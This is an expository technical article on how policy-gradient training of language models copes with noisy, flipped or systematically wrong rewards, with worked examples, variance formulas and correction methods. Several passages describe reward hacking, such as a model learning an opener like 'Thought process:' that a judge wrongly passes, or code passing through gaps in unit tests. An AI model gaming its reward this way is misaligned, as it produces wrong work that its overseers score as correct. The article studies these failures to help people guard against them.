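# Robustness of policy-gradient reinforcement learning to noisy and corrupted rewards

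## Policy-gradient learning and the kinds of reward error

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from scores rather than worked examples. The system produces an output, something outside it returns a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more common. Policy-gradient methods do this directly, by raising the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward. Researchers have used them to make simulated robots walk and to play Atari games, and they are now a standard late stage in training large language models.

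The rewards in that late stage are often wrong. A program may reject a correct answer because of its format, and a person comparing two replies may pick the worse one. The damage depends on the kind of mistake, and telling the kinds apart requires some understanding of how training turns a reward into a change in the model.

### From a reward to an update

The policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt and samples one according to those probabilities. Suppose training samples eight answers to the prompt "You roll two fair dice. What is the probability that the total is even?", whose correct answer is 1/2. Two answers end in "1/2" and one in "0.5", so three are correct. Three more end in "6/11", which comes from treating the eleven possible totals, six of them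 even, as equally likely. The last two end in "1/3" and "5/12". The clean reward, meaning the reward the designer intends, is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the other five.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule for learning from such rewards and called it REINFORCE. After the model answers a prompt x with an output y, its parameters θ change by

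$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where α is the step size, r the reward and b a reference level called the baseline. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that y becomes more likely. A reward above the baseline moves them that way, and a reward below it moves them the opposite way.

Williams proved that the average of this update follows the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which expected reward increases. The average is over both the model's random choice of output and any randomness in the reward, so zero-mean noise (random error that averages to zero for every output) leaves the expected update unchanged. But the theorem applies to whatever reward training receives, so if a checker always rewards "6/11", the update pushes the model towards "6/11".

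With a baseline of zero, the three correct dice answers are pushed up and the five wrong ones are not pushed at all. If the baseline is instead the group's average reward, 3/8, each correct answer gets +5/8 and each wrong one gets −3/8. This difference between an output's reward and a reference level is called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output does not change the average update, because subtracting it is equivalent to adding a constant reward, which would push every output up equally, and the probabilities cannot all rise when they must sum to one. The baseline does change how much individual updates vary around that average.

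With plain policy gradients, repeated steps on the same batch of outputs can move the policy much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, addressed this with PPO, which clips the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one in the training objective. Once an output with a positive advantage is 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it more likely no longer improves the objective. The same holds for making an output with a negative advantage less likely once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. Clipping removes the incentive to move further but does not cap the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states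 explicitly. It also means that the update is no longer simply proportional to the reward, which complicates any argument about noise that rests on REINFORCE alone.

PPO normally takes its reference level from a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward. For a large language model, this second network takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which needs no value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and uses the result in the clipped objective. In the dice case, the standard deviation is 0.48, so a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one gets −0.77.

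Because answers are scored against each other, one wrong reward changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If the checker mistakenly rewards one of the "6/11" answers, the group average rises to 1/2, that answer gets +1, and the three correct answers drop from +1.29 to +1. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare rewards. A single rewarded answer among eight gets +2.65, so a mistaken reward on a prompt the model cannot otherwise solve gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. *Olmo 3* (2025) left the division out because it inflates advantages on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard. It also discarded groups in which every answer had the same reward, since such groups have no advantages to learn from. Those groups are common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, drew eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics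 prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found identical rewards in about two thirds of the groups.

### Where the rewards come from

The older way to obtain rewards for language models is to learn them from human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked alternative replies to the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and PPO then trained the language model on the reward model's scores. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and a separate group on 77.3 percent. Even careful labellers therefore disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs, so the reward model learns from inconsistent rankings.

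The newer approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with an automatic check, called a verifier, that assigns the reward. Olmo 3's training used several verifiers. For mathematics, a rule-based program cleaned up the final answer and used algebra software to compare it with a reference. For code, the verifier ran a set of unit tests. For open-ended chat, a second language model judged the response and returned a score between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer for comparison.

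In medicine, law and finance, a judge often works from a rubric. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe how the reward is calculated for medical questions in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the judge marks it yes or no. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked yes, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. They treat a perfect grader as unattainable, and both human experts and language models as approximations to it.

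Errors enter through all of these routes, including those that look mechanical. In the training runs of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 8.82 percent of sampled programs received a reward through gaps in the unit tests, and nearly half of those programs were wrong.

### Four questions about a wrong reward

Reward errors differ in whether they average to zero for each answer. If a grader tosses a coin for each dice answer and adds or subtracts 0.3, every answer keeps its clean average over many tosses, so the error is zero-mean noise. Random flips don't average to zero. If a fault inverts each reward with probability 0.2, the average for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.8 and the average for a wrong one rises from 0 to 0.2, which shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.6. A random reward, such as a fresh coin toss between 0 and 1 for every answer, removes the gap completely, so it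 is surprising that random rewards raised some models' mathematics scores.

A reward error can be redrawn at random on each visit to a prompt, or it can be persistent, meaning it stays fixed for that prompt. If the answer key for the dice prompt says "6/11", the three "6/11" answers get a reward of 1 and the three correct answers get 0 on every visit, so repeated visits don't correct the error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied a milder error. On each visit, they inverted the test results of a whole group of eight programs with probability p. Each inversion exactly reverses all the group's advantages, but the average over visits is 1 − 2p times the clean advantage, which keeps the right sign as long as p is below one half. If the inversion had stayed fixed for a prompt, every visit to that prompt would have trained the policy in the wrong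 direction.

Real checkers' errors are correlated within a prompt. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on eight answers to the same prompt, which by a standard survey-sampling formula makes the eight equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers. Some of this correlation may only reflect that certain prompts are hard, and Xin did not separate that from the effect of a shared answer format. A language-model judge can make both random and systematic errors. It may score the same dice answer 0.6 once and 0.8 the next time, and this scatter averages out over repeated scoring. But its mean score for that answer may also be too high, and repeated scoring does not correct that.

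*Does the error depend on what the model wrote?* Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it is independent of the prompt and the output given whether the output is correct, and systematic if it is a function of them. For example, a checker that compares strings will always reject "0.5" if its key is "1/2". The effect is large in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Human comparisons can have similar errors. A labeller may prefer a fluent derivation of the wrong answer "6/11" to a bare "0.5", and a reward model fitted to many such mislabelled preferences will reward fluency.

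*Can the model learn to cause it?* Suppose the "5/12" answer happens to open with the words "Thought process:" and the judge tends to pass anything that opens this way. The answer gets a positive advantage, so training makes the opener more likely in later answers. Gupta and Joshi report judges that approved a reply containing only a colon. They call a mistaken reward exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A model can also learn to avoid an error. When the checker rejects "0.5", training shifts the model towards writing "1/2", which takes some time but does little other harm.

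| Error | Averages to zero for each answer? | Redrawn or fixed? | Depends on what the model wrote? | Can the model learn to cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | Yes | Redrawn | No | No |
| Random flips | No | Redrawn | Only on whether it is right | No |
| Random reward | No | Redrawn | Only on whether it is right | No |
| Judge scatter | Around the judge's own mean | Redrawn | The mean does | Not the scatter; possibly a bias in the mean |
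| Mislabelled preferences | Rarely | Fixed once the reward model has learned them | Often | Often |
| Wrong answer key | No | Fixed for the prompt | Yes | Only by learning that prompt's wrong answer |
| Rejected format | No | Fixed | Yes | It learns to avoid it |
| Exploitable false positive | No | Fixed | Yes | Yes |

### False positive rate, false negative rate and J

For rewards of 0 and 1, a few numbers describe how often a verifier errs and in which direction. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it does not. Suppose the judge in the dice case passes both "1/2" answers, fails "0.5", passes the "5/12" answer with the opener and fails the remaining four. It has paid one wrong answer in five and refused one right answer in three, so the rates are 1/5 and 1/3. (Real estimates need far more than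 eight answers.)

J is one minus the false positive and false negative rates, here 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 = 7/15, or about 0.47. It equals the average reward of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, 2/3 − 1/5. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, an uninformative one has 0, and a misleading one has a negative value. When errors depend only on whether the output is right, as Gupta and Joshi set out, the expected observed reward is the false positive rate plus J times the clean reward. Subtracting the group average removes the constant term, leaving the clean signal scaled by J. Accuracy is a poor substitute for J, because a judge that fails all eight dice answers is right about five of them but has a J of zero.

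In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how errors of this simple sort affect GRPO. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers to a prompt shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it grows until wrong answers dominate.

But the same verifier can have very different values of J on different prompts. With "6/11" as the key, the dice prompt has a false positive rate of 3/5 and a false negative rate of 1, so J is −0.6 on that prompt, however accurate the checker is on average over thousands of others. J can also change during training, even if the judge stays the same. If the model learns to open every answer, right or wrong, with "Thought process:", the judge passes everything, the false positive rate rises from 1/5 to 1, and J falls to zero. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to an exploitable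 error.

### Slower learning or different learning

Rad and colleagues ask in their title whether reward error changes the rate of learning or its fate. Egashira and colleagues distinguish three bad outcomes: delays, plateaus and collapses. In a delay, true performance lags behind that of training on clean rewards but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau it stalls at a lower level, and in a collapse it falls. In their arithmetic experiments, random errors and systematic false negatives mostly produced delays, while systematic false positives produced plateaus and collapses. Gupta and Joshi reach much the same view across the literature, but add that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget. The evidence is narrower than 58 studies might suggest, since 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

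The distinction between errors that average to zero and errors that don't matters most where good judgement is scarce. A doctor or lawyer can check only a small sample of what a model writes in training. A cheap judge can score all of it, but its mistakes may be persistent or exploitable. Another option is to reward only a random sample that the expert has checked, and scale up those rewards to compensate for the unchecked outputs. The resulting errors average to zero but are individually very large. Choosing between the two methods requires knowing how much zero-mean noise policy-gradient training can tolerate, and how badly it goes wrong when the errors do not average out.

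## Random noise that averages to zero

Williams's theorem implies that zero-mean noise leaves the expected update unchanged, and a short proof shows which assumptions this needs. The noise does make each individual update less reliable, by an amount that has an exact formula. More samples or smaller steps can compensate, but the theory of how small the steps must be is recent and covers only very simple problems.

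### The average update stays the same

Write the observed reward as r + η, where r is the clean reward for output y to prompt x and η is the noise. With a baseline b, one sample gives the gradient estimate

$$\hat g = (r + \eta - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Statisticians call the last factor, the direction that makes y more likely, the score. Hold x and y fixed and average over the noise alone. Neither the score nor the baseline depends on η, so

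$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid x,y] = \big(r - b + \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid x,y]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is the estimate that the clean reward would have given. Since this holds for every output, it also holds on average over the outputs the model samples, and the expected policy gradient is the clean one.

The proof assumes that the noise has mean zero given the prompt and the output, and that the update is linear in the reward. A mean of zero over the whole training set does not satisfy the first assumption. If a grader adds 0.3 to every fluent answer and subtracts 0.3 from every terse one, the errors may cancel across the set, but training will still push the model towards fluency. Random flips of the reward also violate this assumption. The second assumption makes the average of the updates equal the update for the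 average reward. It requires a baseline that does not depend on the noise in the reward, a condition that *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states as independence between each answer's baseline and its reward.

The noise can be larger for long answers than for short ones, or grow during training. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) allows for both in its convergence proof, which assumes only that each action's average reward is correct and that extreme values are rare.

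In a task with many steps, the argument applies to the reward at each step. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved this for REINFORCE on tasks of fixed length in *On Training in Imagination*. They also showed that when the errors have a systematic part, the mean squared error of the gradient has two terms. One is a variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of sampled trajectories. The other is the squared length of the gradient of the expected bias, which more sampling does not reduce.

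### What the noise costs

Noise adds η times the score to each estimate. Because η averages to zero for every output, this extra term is uncorrelated with the rest, and the covariances simply add. For independent noise of variance s²,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g_{\text{clean}}) + s^2 F, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^{\top}\big]$$

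The matrix F, the second moment of the score, is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how much the model's output probabilities shift when its parameters change slightly, so the noise is largest in the parameter directions that shift those probabilities most. Averaging N independent samples divides the expression by N.

A baseline cannot remove the s² that noise adds. For a given output, the squared advantage averages (r − b)² + s², and a good choice of b shrinks only the first term. Subtracting a baseline does remove errors that all samples share. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) shows that adding a constant μ to every advantage leaves the mean gradient unchanged but adds a covariance term that grows with μ². Subtracting μ removes that term. Similarly, if a judge marks all eight answers in a GRPO group 0.2 too low, subtracting the group average cancels the error. If the eight errors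 are independent, the subtraction leaves seven eighths of their variance.

A small example shows how many more samples noisy rewards require. A policy chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, each with probability 0.5, and the baseline is 0.5. A single parameter sets the probability of the good action through the logistic function, so the score is +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one. Without noise, the good action gives a gradient estimate of (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and the bad action gives (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Both equal the exact gradient, so one sample is enough.

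If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the rewards, the score multiplies it by ±0.5. A sample's gradient then has a standard deviation of 0.5 around its mean of 0.25, and 31 percent of samples point the wrong way. The average of n samples has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so with 16 samples the mean is two standard errors above zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, one sample's gradient has a standard deviation of 5, 48 percent of samples point the wrong way, and reaching two standard errors takes 1,600 samples. The number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation and inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two rewards.

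The number of samples required grows further if the good action is rare. If the policy picks that action with probability p, the signal is p(1 − p) and the noise has a standard deviation of s√(p(1 − p)). Both shrink as p approaches zero, but the signal shrinks faster. With reward noise of standard deviation 1, the requirement rises from 16 samples to about 400 when the policy picks the good action once in a hundred tries, even with the best possible baseline.

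Over many updates, the signal adds up faster than the noise. After T steps of size α along a roughly constant gradient g, the signal moves the parameters by αTg, while the noise scatters them with a standard deviation proportional to αs√T. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps gives the same progress with half the noise variance, so a smaller learning rate has much the same effect as a larger batch. Assuming a constant gradient is optimistic, though, because each noisy step changes the policy, which determines the outputs that training sees next.

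Noise also accumulates within a long task. For K trajectories of H steps, Timor and colleagues bound the added variance by

$$\frac{s^2\, H\, W^2}{K\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where W² is the average over trajectories of the largest squared score, and the discount γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the term (1 − γ)² alone multiplies the bound by 10,000. This is only an upper limit, and the paper's experiments test its other results. For a single step with γ = 0, the bound equals the exact total variance from the formula above.

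Timor and colleagues use the same bound to show how to spend a fixed budget on rewards. If a reward costs c per trajectory and has noise variance s²(c), the best price minimises c × s²(c). More accurate rewards are therefore worth buying if doubling the price cuts the variance by more than half; if it cuts the variance by less than half, it is better to buy cheaper rewards for more trajectories. Averaging two equally good annotators doubles the price and halves the variance, so by this calculation it is as good as using one annotator on twice as many trajectories. However, the calculation ignores the variance that comes from sampling outputs, which extra trajectories also reduce, so using one annotator on more trajectories should be better wherever new outputs are cheap to generate. All of this assumes that the cheap rewards are right on average.

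### Convergence with noisy gradients

The final policy can still be poor even if the updates point in the right direction on average. Theorists have mostly studied this in the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of a fixed set of actions and sees a noisy reward for it. The policy has one parameter per action, and the softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities. Theorists usually measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

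*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard analysis of noisy gradient ascent. The expected progress from one small step grows in proportion to the step size, and the penalty for variance grows with its square. Near a solution the true gradient vanishes, and if the variance doesn't vanish with it, the penalty eventually exceeds the progress. The standard remedy is to keep shrinking the steps.

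Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that softmax policies don't need this remedy when rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. Each update multiplies the noise by the score, which goes to zero for the favoured action as the policy settles on it, so the noise shrinks along with the signal. With a small constant step, the expected shortfall after t updates falls in proportion to 1/t. They also ran simulations with ten actions, average rewards between 0 and 1, and normal noise of standard deviation 1, which is larger than any gap between the actions' averages. The shortfall followed the 1/t rate over two million updates, even though the theorem doesn't cover normal noise, which is unbounded. When the best action started with a probability of only 0.02 or 0.03, the policy still settled on it after a long plateau.

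*Small steps no more* (2025) extended the convergence result to any constant learning rate, however large, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended it to policies built on linear features. Both results concern the limit, and a learner can lose a lot of reward before reaching it. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (2025), Baudry, Johnson and colleagues found that with two actions, the learning rate has a sharp threshold proportional to the gap between the average rewards. Regret grows only logarithmically with time below this threshold, but can grow as a power of time above it.

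Jia and Ouyang guarantee logarithmic regret for learning rates below 2Δ/(ds²), where d is the number of actions, Δ is the smallest gap and s² is the variance of the noise. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, this limit is 1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.01 when it has a standard deviation of 10. The limit falls by a factor of 100, the same factor by which the number of samples rose in the example above.

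With many actions, even a learning rate that meets this condition can be too large in practice. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a problem with two good actions, one slightly worse than the other, and many poor ones. Training quickly shifts probability from the poor actions to the two good ones, but unevenly, because noise gives one of them a lead and the policy then chooses it more often. Unless the learning rate is of the order of Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two good actions' mean rewards, nearly all the probability can end up on one of them, chosen almost at random, before there is enough data to tell which is better.

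Regret then grows in proportion to time. This doesn't contradict Jia and Ouyang, because their bound contains a term exponential in the number of actions, so with many actions the guarantee is weak until training has run for a very long time. Lattimore worked with a continuous-time approximation, but the companion paper *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proved that small enough steps also keep regret low in the ordinary discrete algorithm.

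Regret grows in proportion to time here, but slowly, because the learner loses only the small gap between two nearly equal actions at each step. The thresholds give no usable number for a language model, whose outputs are practically unlimited and all share parameters, but the mechanism is more likely to apply to one. When several kinds of answer are almost equally good, noisy rewards and large steps can leave the choice among them to chance.

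### An unbiased update can still settle on a bad action

The results so far concern the plain policy gradient. The natural policy gradient rescales the update by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which makes learning much faster when the gradient is exact, and researchers often interpret PPO as a version of it. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that this method can fail when it has to estimate the gradient from sampled actions. The estimate is unbiased, but it divides by the probability of the sampled action, so its variance is unbounded. With positive probability, the policy ends up choosing a bad action forever.

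Chung and colleagues show how a learner can settle on the wrong action even when its gradient estimates are correct on average. They use a bandit with two actions, fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. When each action has probability 0.5, the natural gradient estimate is +4 if the learner samples the good action and −2 if it samples the bad one, which gives the correct average of +1. But because both rewards are above the baseline, each update reinforces whichever action the learner sampled. A few bad picks in a row make the next bad pick more likely, and the learner can eventually stop sampling the good action. In 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5, 14 and 22 percent ended on the bad action at three increasing step sizes.

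In this bandit, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure, but lower variance alone may not explain why. Chung and colleagues tested a bandit with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using two baselines set equally far above and below the one that minimises the variance. Both gave the same variance, yet some runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the second-best action, while every plotted run with the higher one reached the best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly shows that, for the natural gradient, a baseline equal to the policy's average reward guarantees convergence by making the updates less aggressive, even though their variance stays unbounded.

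The rewards in these proofs of failure are noise-free, and all the randomness comes from which action the learner samples. In 2021, Mei and colleagues left open which of their conclusions hold for noisy rewards. Noise does create the same kind of harmful update. In the earlier two-action example, noise with standard deviation 1 lifts the bad action's reward above a baseline of 0.5 about 31 percent of the time the learner picks it, and each time the update makes that action more likely. Mei and colleagues also proved that a learner with only its own samples can either be certain of reaching the best action, at a rate no better than 1/t, or learn faster with some chance of never reaching it.

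### Heavy-tailed noise

The variance formula assumes that the noise has a finite variance. Some noise, called heavy-tailed, takes extreme values so often that its variance is infinite. If its mean is still zero, the expected gradient is still correct, but averaging reduces the error much more slowly. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples when the variance is finite, but eight times as many when the chance of a noise value larger than z falls only as z to the power −1.5.

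The convergence theorems mostly exclude noise with infinite variance. Mei and colleagues assume bounded rewards, and the condition that Jia and Ouyang place on extreme values in the ordinary discrete algorithm rules out any noise whose tails follow a power law. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) shows that infinite variance can make a method that learns to predict future reward fail, and addresses this by clipping the gradient at a limit that changes during training. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* proves that plain stochastic gradient descent converges under some kinds of infinite-variance noise. But for objectives like expected reward, which have more than one peak or plateau, such proofs usually guarantee only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. Mei, Zhong and colleagues note that every policy that always picks the same action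 is such a point, however bad the action. Infinite variance does not arise with verifier scores between 0 and 1, whose variance cannot exceed 1/4, or with the scaled-up rewards of a sparse expert sample, whose variance is large but finite.

### Steps that are not linear in the reward

Practical algorithms break the second assumption of the proof in several ways. GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which noise inflates, so real differences between answers count for less. If all eight answers in a group deserve the same reward, training without noise makes no update from that group, but noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 produces advantages as large as any other group's, because the division scales them up. These updates average to zero, but they could be common, since many groups have identical rewards. Limiting rewards to a fixed range biases their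 averages. If noise of standard deviation 1 is added to rewards of 0 and 1, and training then trims the results to between 0 and 1, the average rewards become 0.32 and 0.68. PPO's clipping is also nonlinear, since the sign of the advantage decides which of its two limits applies, and noise can reverse the sign. The Adam optimizer divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. In the two-action example with noise of standard deviation 10 and one sample per update, that typical size is about 5 and the signal is still 0.25, so Adam moves along the signal at about a twentieth of its noise-free speed.

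## Flipped rewards and the correction for known error rates

A checker that flips rewards at random gives nearly every answer the wrong average reward, so the theorem about zero-mean noise doesn't cover it. The flips are still often harmless, because when the reward is 0 or 1, the bias has a simple form that leaves right answers with a higher average reward than wrong ones.

### Why flips between 0 and 1 keep the ranking

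Recall that when errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the observed reward averages the false positive rate plus J times the clean reward. With ρ₊ for the false positive rate, ρ₋ for the false negative rate, r for the clean reward and r̃ for the observed one, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_+ + (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\,r = \rho_+ + J\,r$$

The errors multiply each average reward by J and add ρ₊, which shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J. If ρ₊ is 0.2 and ρ₋ is 0.3, then J is 0.5, wrong answers average 0.2, and right answers average 0.7. Right answers still average more than wrong ones as long as J is positive.

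The shift does not affect the average update, but the rescaling multiplies that update by J. These flips therefore halve the average step for REINFORCE and for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Doubling the learning rate restores the average step but makes the updates noisier.

Flipped rewards weaken the gradient of ordinary GRPO more on some prompts than on others. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2026) shows that flips multiply the gradient by Jσ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards on a prompt and σ̃ that of the observed rewards. When the model gets half its answers right, σ and σ̃ are almost equal and the factor is 0.50. When it gets only 5 percent right, flips cause most of the spread in the observed rewards, σ̃ is nearly twice σ, and the factor drops to 0.26. The gradient shrinks about as much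 on prompts the model almost always solves.

The ranking argument also holds for each prompt separately. If J is 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones, the expected gradient from each prompt still points in the right direction, but easy prompts get three times as much weight relative to hard ones as they would with clean rewards.

All of this depends on the judge's errors being independent of the answer's content, apart from whether it is right. Suppose one wrong answer in eight opens with "Thought process:", and the judge passes 90 percent of those but only 10 percent of the other wrong answers. The overall false positive rate is still 0.2 and J is still 0.5. But wrong answers with that opener receive an average reward of 0.9, against 0.7 for right answers, so training will favour them.

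### Confusion between several reward levels

With more than two reward levels, the ranking can fail even if the errors depend only on the true level. Take a judge that scores answers 0, 0.5 or 1, with these probabilities:

| Clean reward | Observed 0 | Observed 0.5 | Observed 1 | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

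The judge gives the correct score at least 60 percent of the time at every level, yet half-right answers get a higher average score than fully right ones, so training would teach the model to leave its answers incomplete. The reversal requires lopsided errors. If the judge were equally likely to err at every level and picked one of the other two scores at random when it did, the average score would again be a shifted and rescaled version of the correct one, and the ranking would hold for any error probability below two thirds.

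The three rows of probabilities form a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the chance that reward level j shows up as level k. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, use this matrix to undo the bias, adapting a method for learning from mislabelled data. They replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, chosen so that its average equals the clean reward. If R is the list of reward levels, the list of surrogates is

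$$\hat R = C^{-1} R$$

which exists whenever C is invertible. For the judge in the table, an observed 0 becomes 0.03, an observed 0.5 becomes −0.3 and an observed 1 becomes 1.7. Half-right answers get a 1 too often, and the negative score for an observed 0.5 takes the surplus back. A half-right answer now averages 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.5, as it should, and a fully right one averages 1.

With two levels, the surrogate reduces to

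$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{J}$$

If a wrong answer is scored 1 with probability 0.2 and a right answer is scored 0 with probability 0.3, the correction replaces an observed 1 with 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and an observed 0 with −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. A right answer then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The corrected reward therefore equals the true reward plus zero-mean noise, so Williams's theorem applies again.

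That noise can be large. Its variance is ρ₋(1 − ρ₋)/J² for a right answer and ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)/J² for a wrong one, here 0.84 and 0.64. If the error rates rise to 0.4 and 0.5, J falls to 0.1, the surrogates become 6 and −4, and both variances are about 25. The increase comes mostly from dividing by J², since the numerators can't exceed 1/4.

Wang and colleagues proved their guarantees for Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. With surrogate rewards and suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning converges with probability one to the optimal values in any finite problem. They also bounded the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy, and noise multiplies this bound by 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) equals J, so the bound is 4 times larger at J = 0.5 and 100 times larger at J = 0.1.

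With many reward levels, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues divided the continuous reward of one control task into 17 intervals. If a tenth of these rewards moved to another interval at random, the bound would rise 36-fold, although the surrogate's variance would be only about a quarter higher than that of the observed rewards. In their control tasks and Atari games, training on surrogates usually beat training on the flipped rewards.

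All of this requires knowing C. When C is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it by majority vote: they collect the rewards observed for the same action in the same state, treat the most frequent one as true, and count how often the others occur. This requires a fixed true reward, errors drawn anew on each visit, and many visits to the same state and action. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so it seldom provides those repeated visits. If the answer key is wrong, every visit returns the same wrong reward, and the method treats it as true. Some assumption about the errors is unavoidable, because an earlier no-free-lunch theorem, which Wang and colleagues cite, shows that unrestricted corruption can mislead any learner.

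### The dynamics of GRPO under flips

Rad and colleagues study where GRPO ends up after long training on uncorrected flips, which neither the ranking nor the surrogate shows. They treat each prompt as a small bandit problem whose actions are the recurring ways of solving the prompt. Their mean-field analysis replaces the random updates with their average and the separate steps with continuous time.

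Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. On average, GRPO's advantages separate right answers from wrong ones by J/σ̃. The model's underlying preference for wrong answers (its logit) falls in proportion to this gap times p(1 − p), since training needs both kinds of answer to compare. The probability p then responds to the logit with another factor of p(1 − p). Together these give the law of motion

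$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1, which is why the sign of J settles whether wrong answers die out or take over. At J = 0 only the luck of finite samples moves the model. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning and leaves its fate alone, and their code-generation runs showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

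The value of p also stops changing at p = 1, whatever the verifier's quality. If the model never produces a right answer to a prompt, training has nothing to reinforce, and a perfect verifier does no better than a poor one. When a problem has several correct solution methods, the analysis predicts that the one with the highest initial probability eventually replaces the others.

Rad and colleagues estimate that learning takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5, but their own equation gives that figure only when the model is wrong about half the time. The ratio of learning speed with noisy rewards to learning speed with clean rewards is Jσ/σ̃, as El Mansouri and colleagues also derive. At error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, learning is more than four times slower when the model is wrong on 5 percent of its answers, and about nine times slower when it is wrong on 1 percent.

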